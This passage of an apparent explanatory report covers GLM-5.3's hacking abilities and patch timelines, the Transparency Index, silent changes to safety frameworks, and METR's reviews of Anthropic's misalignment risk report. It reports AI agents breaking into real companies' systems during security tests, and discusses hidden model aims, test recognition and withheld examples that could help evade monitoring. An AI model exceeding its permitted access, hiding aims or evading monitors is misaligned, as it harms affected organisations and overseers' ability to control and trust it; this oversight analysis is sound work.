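If writing the patch takes two weeks and most users need another eight to install it, a defender must find the flaw at least ten weeks before a comparable open model appears. A lag of seven months, or about 30 weeks, leaves 20 weeks for searching. A lag of four months leaves about seven weeks, almost two thirds less, and a lag of three months leaves about three. The eight weeks is an assumption, and many hospitals and factories take much longer to update their computers.

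Figures from Anthropic's search of open-source software suggest that 140 days was too short. By day 45, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported. At a constant pace, they would have patched about 233 by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, or 44 per cent of the flaws already reported in May. The real pace may have been faster, since many of those reports were recent, but Anthropic expected thousands more of its model's findings to prove serious.

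Most organisations had a head start of less than 140 days, because only Project Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, 77 days before GLM-5.3's weights were released, and could not use it for 19 of those days. Fable 5 also blocked many requests that defenders need to make. Most organisations benefited from the head start mainly through patches that other people had written.

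A published patch can also show an attacker where the flaw was, and ExploitBench tests whether a model can use the patch to build an attack. GLM-5.3's good results on this test are therefore most worrying for people who put off updates. Japan's institute suggests that security teams could use such results, along with existing warnings about flaws, to decide which updates to install first, but it has not yet tested whether this would improve their decisions.

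### Open models in defenders' hands

Releasing the weights also helps defenders. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, according to Axios. Investigators have to study malicious code and retrace the intruder's steps, which a filter may mistake for an attack.

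A programme for verified users could solve the same problem, but a company that has just been hacked may not have time to apply. With an open-weight model, it can start at once and keep the evidence on its own computers. This is a good argument for having a capable open model available, but a weaker one for releasing GLM-5.3 so quickly, because GLM-5.2 was already good enough for this investigation.

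### Anthropic's warning and Lambert's reply

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious people, though they agreed that it could also help defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned, three days after Z.AI's announcement, about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills.

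Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. By then the weights had been public for six weeks, and nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco's account, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Lambert's observation is evidence against the most alarming predictions, in which criminals would cause obvious damage almost immediately. It is weaker evidence against quieter misuse, because victims may take months to notice an intruder, and investigators who find malicious code may be unable to tell which model wrote it. Six weeks is also a short time for a criminal group to build a new tool into its work. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in 2019, when it found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2.

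Later in October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". In the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models and cybersecurity (Lambert, 2026). Five days later, Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

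The disclosures do not settle the question, because people often report flaws so that others can repair them, and a rise in reports could mean that defenders are using AI well. Lambert took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but thought the cryptocurrency industry had been hacked too often to be a good indicator of new harm.

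Attackers use open models. In August, the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That report came out before GLM-5.3's weights were released, so the attackers cannot have downloaded them. Japan's institute also cites a case in which intruders installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had hijacked. These cases make misuse of GLM-5.3 plausible, but they do not show how much the model has added to the danger.

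### Who gains from which answer

The dispute was part of a longer argument over open weights. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had published a joint letter supporting open-weight models. By October, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling for more American open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged caution.

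Most of the participants had money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose business when customers choose a cheaper open one. In UK AISI's tests, tasks that both models solved reliably cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, Microsoft rents out computers for running them, and Meta releases some open models itself. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and Irregular benefits when companies worry about AI attacks. Lambert had publicly doubted the danger, so his reputation was at stake.

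Z.AI had perhaps the most to gain from publicity. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, but CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January. Much of investors' enthusiasm had followed GLM-5.2. A warning that the next model was almost too good at hacking could also advertise it, as critics had said of OpenAI and GPT-2. However, Z.AI's shares fell 3.6 per cent on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

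Commercial motives are a reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell models. CAISI is one source, though it belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. Japan's institute is harder to suspect of bias against GLM-5.3. It had published a fairly reassuring report about open models and then got a result that seemed to confirm the report. It later found and corrected the error that had made the model look harmless.

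## Outside checks on disclosure: the Transparency Index and METR's review of Anthropic

Japan's institute could check Z.AI's claims about GLM-5.3 because anyone can download the model. Much of what developers publish concerns things outsiders cannot download, such as training data, the monitoring of users, or how a model behaves inside the company. Outsiders check such claims in two main ways. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much each company discloses. METR, whose staff ran the 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could survive without human help, reads a company's argument that its models are safe and judges whether the evidence supports it.

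### A hundred indicators

The Index has appeared three times since October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which has 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information a company could publish about its leading model. Notes and an example explain what counts as sufficient. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

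About a third of the indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, human labour and computing power. Another third cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and whether outsiders tested it. The rest cover how the company distributes the model, what users may do with it and how it affects society.

The Transparency Index awards a point for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. One indicator in the earlier editions was the energy used in training. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. A company that had used a hundred times as much could have earned the same point by publishing its figure. In 2025, AI21 no longer gave a figure, and using less energy would not have earned it the point on this indicator.

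A developer that published alarming safety test results and released the model anyway could score as well on the Transparency Index as one with reassuring results. Because the points are added together, a company can also make up for missing safety tests by disclosing details about its data.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far, and met six indicators that no other company met. xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

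Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Such overlap had led OpenAI to leave BIG-bench out of GPT-4's results.

### Why the average rose and fell

| Edition | Companies | Who supplied the information | Indicators | Average | Top score |
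|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the Index | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | Revised 100 | 40.7 | 95 |

The paper's summary gives the last average as 40. The method changed each time, so the large rise in 2024 and the large fall afterward may not reflect real changes in how open companies were.

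In 2024, companies could use their reports to publish new information, and did so for 16.6 indicators on average. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 41, so most of the 21-point rise came from companies answering the Index's own questions. Getting this information published was an achievement for the researchers, but it does not show that companies had become more open in their ordinary documents.

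Six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, did not prepare a report in 2025, so the researchers searched for their information with the help of AI agents and checked every result by hand. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024, when it wrote a report, to 18 in 2025. The missing report may explain part of that fall, but Anthropic also stopped submitting one and lost only 5 points. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report in 2025.

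The mix of companies changed too. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would have been 45.5. Some of the revised indicators also require more detail, such as the five main sources for each way a company obtains data. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have received different scores.

Some of the decline was real, since AI21's energy figure is missing however the points are counted. Rankings within a single year are also safer than the averages, because all the companies are scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI ranked fifth and Meta last.

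Developers with open-weight flagship models averaged about 50 points on the Transparency Index in 2025, compared with about 35 for closed developers. IBM and AI21, which averaged 81, account for the entire lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30, less than the closed developers.

### Changes to safety frameworks

A company can also rewrite what it has disclosed. Developers' safety frameworks state which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection, and what the company will do if a model has them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often developers changed these promises without telling readers.

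Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven had published more than one version. Zhu compared the old and new texts of twelve revisions one promise at a time, 710 in all. He counted a change as material if it affected what the promise covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

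For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the promise had changed and in which direction. xAI made four of the revisions and gave no account of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of these and partly announced 134, for example by mentioning a group of promises without explaining what had happened to each. They did not mention the remaining 118.

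Zhu's silent revision rate has two versions. The lenient rate counts only changes that the company did not mention, which were 118 of 392, or 30 per cent. The strict rate also counts partly announced changes and is 64 per cent.

| Revision | Material changes | Lenient rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 15% | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 31% | 67% |
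| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 24% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 41% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 11% | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 42% | 67% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 62% | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 25% | 71% |

Of the 306 changes to existing promises across all twelve revisions, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, companies made 70 per cent of the weakenings silently, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

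Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated one danger threshold with a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the figure and the dates, while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. It later made outside testing discretionary and left this change out of its twelve-item list of changes.

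The lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. No other person coded the changes independently, so Zhu used language models to check his work. Their labels often differed from his on whether an announcement was clear or only partial. In a sample of disputed types of change, two models' labels matched his far more often on whether the company had mentioned the change at all. All of these models were versions of Claude, made by one of the companies in the study. The strict rate also falls to 49 per cent when Zhu counts changed sections instead of individual promises. He published his data so that others could repeat the work.

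A company may leave a change off its list of changes without meaning to hide it, because the people who write the list may describe the main themes and overlook the details. That would not explain why weakenings were left off more often, though those people may have been prouder of the additions.

Anthropic has the best practice of the seven developers. It published a marked-up comparison showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. In its account of that revision, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promises to act alone, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but outsiders can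 judge each change only if they know about it.

California's law requires large developers to explain important changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a list of changes. Zhu proposes that companies identify every promise they have altered, which neither requires. His results do not suggest that the existing rules have helped. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before 2026 and 67 per cent for the five since California's law took effect, though these are too few to establish a trend.

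### Anthropic's risk report

A company can keep its promises, publish everything on the Index's list and still be wrong about how dangerous its models are. A reviewer has to examine the company's reasoning to judge whether its risk assessment is right.

Anthropic sets out its reasoning in a risk report. Unlike a system card, a risk report covers a company's models over several months, including those that only its staff can use. Anthropic published its second, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), in August. It covers automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog.

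The section on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, which fall into four groups.

| Subject | What Anthropic claimed |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| Aims | Known misalignment would do little harm; severe hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely; hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations poses little risk |
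| Safeguards | Monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, and are "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has hidden bad aims in every situation |
| Completeness | The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong; the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

Anthropic bases its claim about hidden aims on experience with earlier models, experiments with models trained to misbehave, a review of the current models' training, and tests of those models. It lists several ways the claim could be wrong. For example, models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, as Apollo Research suspected of GPT-6 Astra, and their abilities might increase suddenly as they get larger.

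### Why METR agreed, and what it doubted

METR's review came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. This was their best guess, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims.

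They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They could still agree that the risk was low, because a misaligned model can do little damage if it is not capable enough.

But a conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities may not last long. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has harmful hidden aims, and a 1 in 100 chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The overall risk is 1 in 1,000. If a more capable successor raises the second figure to 1 in 2, the overall risk becomes 1 in 20, even though the company knows as much about the model's aims as before. METR's reasons for its verdict on the current model are therefore more useful for judging the next one than the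 verdict itself.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since they could help someone avoid the monitoring, but leaving them out made the public version more reassuring.

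Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight". They based it only on the internal report and ran no tests of their own.

METR had reached a similar verdict before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February. Anthropic argued there that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of METR's own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field of research.

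In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject in the August report. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, and listed the change in the new one. Without that listing, reviewers who had only the new report could not have known that the threshold had changed.

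### What reviewers need from the company

METR depends on Anthropic for permission to publish as well as for evidence. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented, and these changes didn't alter any conclusions.

The November work went into much more detail, and Anthropic removed much more. Anthropic had given METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

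Readers could therefore follow the reasoning of the shallow review but had to take much of the deeper one on trust. Anthropic's reason for withholding details is plausible, since an account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to its rivals. But outsiders cannot check it, just as they cannot check OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-4's training secret.

METR's main protection is a right to disclose whether the company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. In November it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. Without such a right, readers could not tell whether a review was complete or the company had removed the most worrying material.

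Anthropic has given METR more access over time. For a review of an earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the report and some other private evidence. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. It can still remove confidential information, as the November study shows.

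Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, and that staff found a fourth incident, from January, in those records in August while collecting material for METR.

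Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious as those four. Six people could not have read the suspicious records themselves, at more than 1.5 million each. Even reviewers with full access have to rely on a company's tools, and sometimes on its models, to decide what to read.

### Whether METR is independent

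Amodei proposed in September that every leading AI company should accept embedded reviewers such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small for this role and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The field is small enough that such ties are hard to avoid. Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores. A colleague then reviewed his contributions.

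METR's reviews since then are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate". Social ties could still influence METR more subtly, such as by making it readier to accept conclusions with weak evidence. The best test would be a review by another organisation with the same access and no such ties.

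Money can have a similar effect. A private firm that a developer hires to attack its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, may want to be hired again. A reviewer can also lose free access, computers and office space.

Gyges makes its strongest argument about authority. A bank supervisor is backed by a regulator's legal powers, while METR can publish an objection but cannot delay a release, and it has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a large developer to do without a reviewer altogether, though the developer may still be able to look for a more lenient one.
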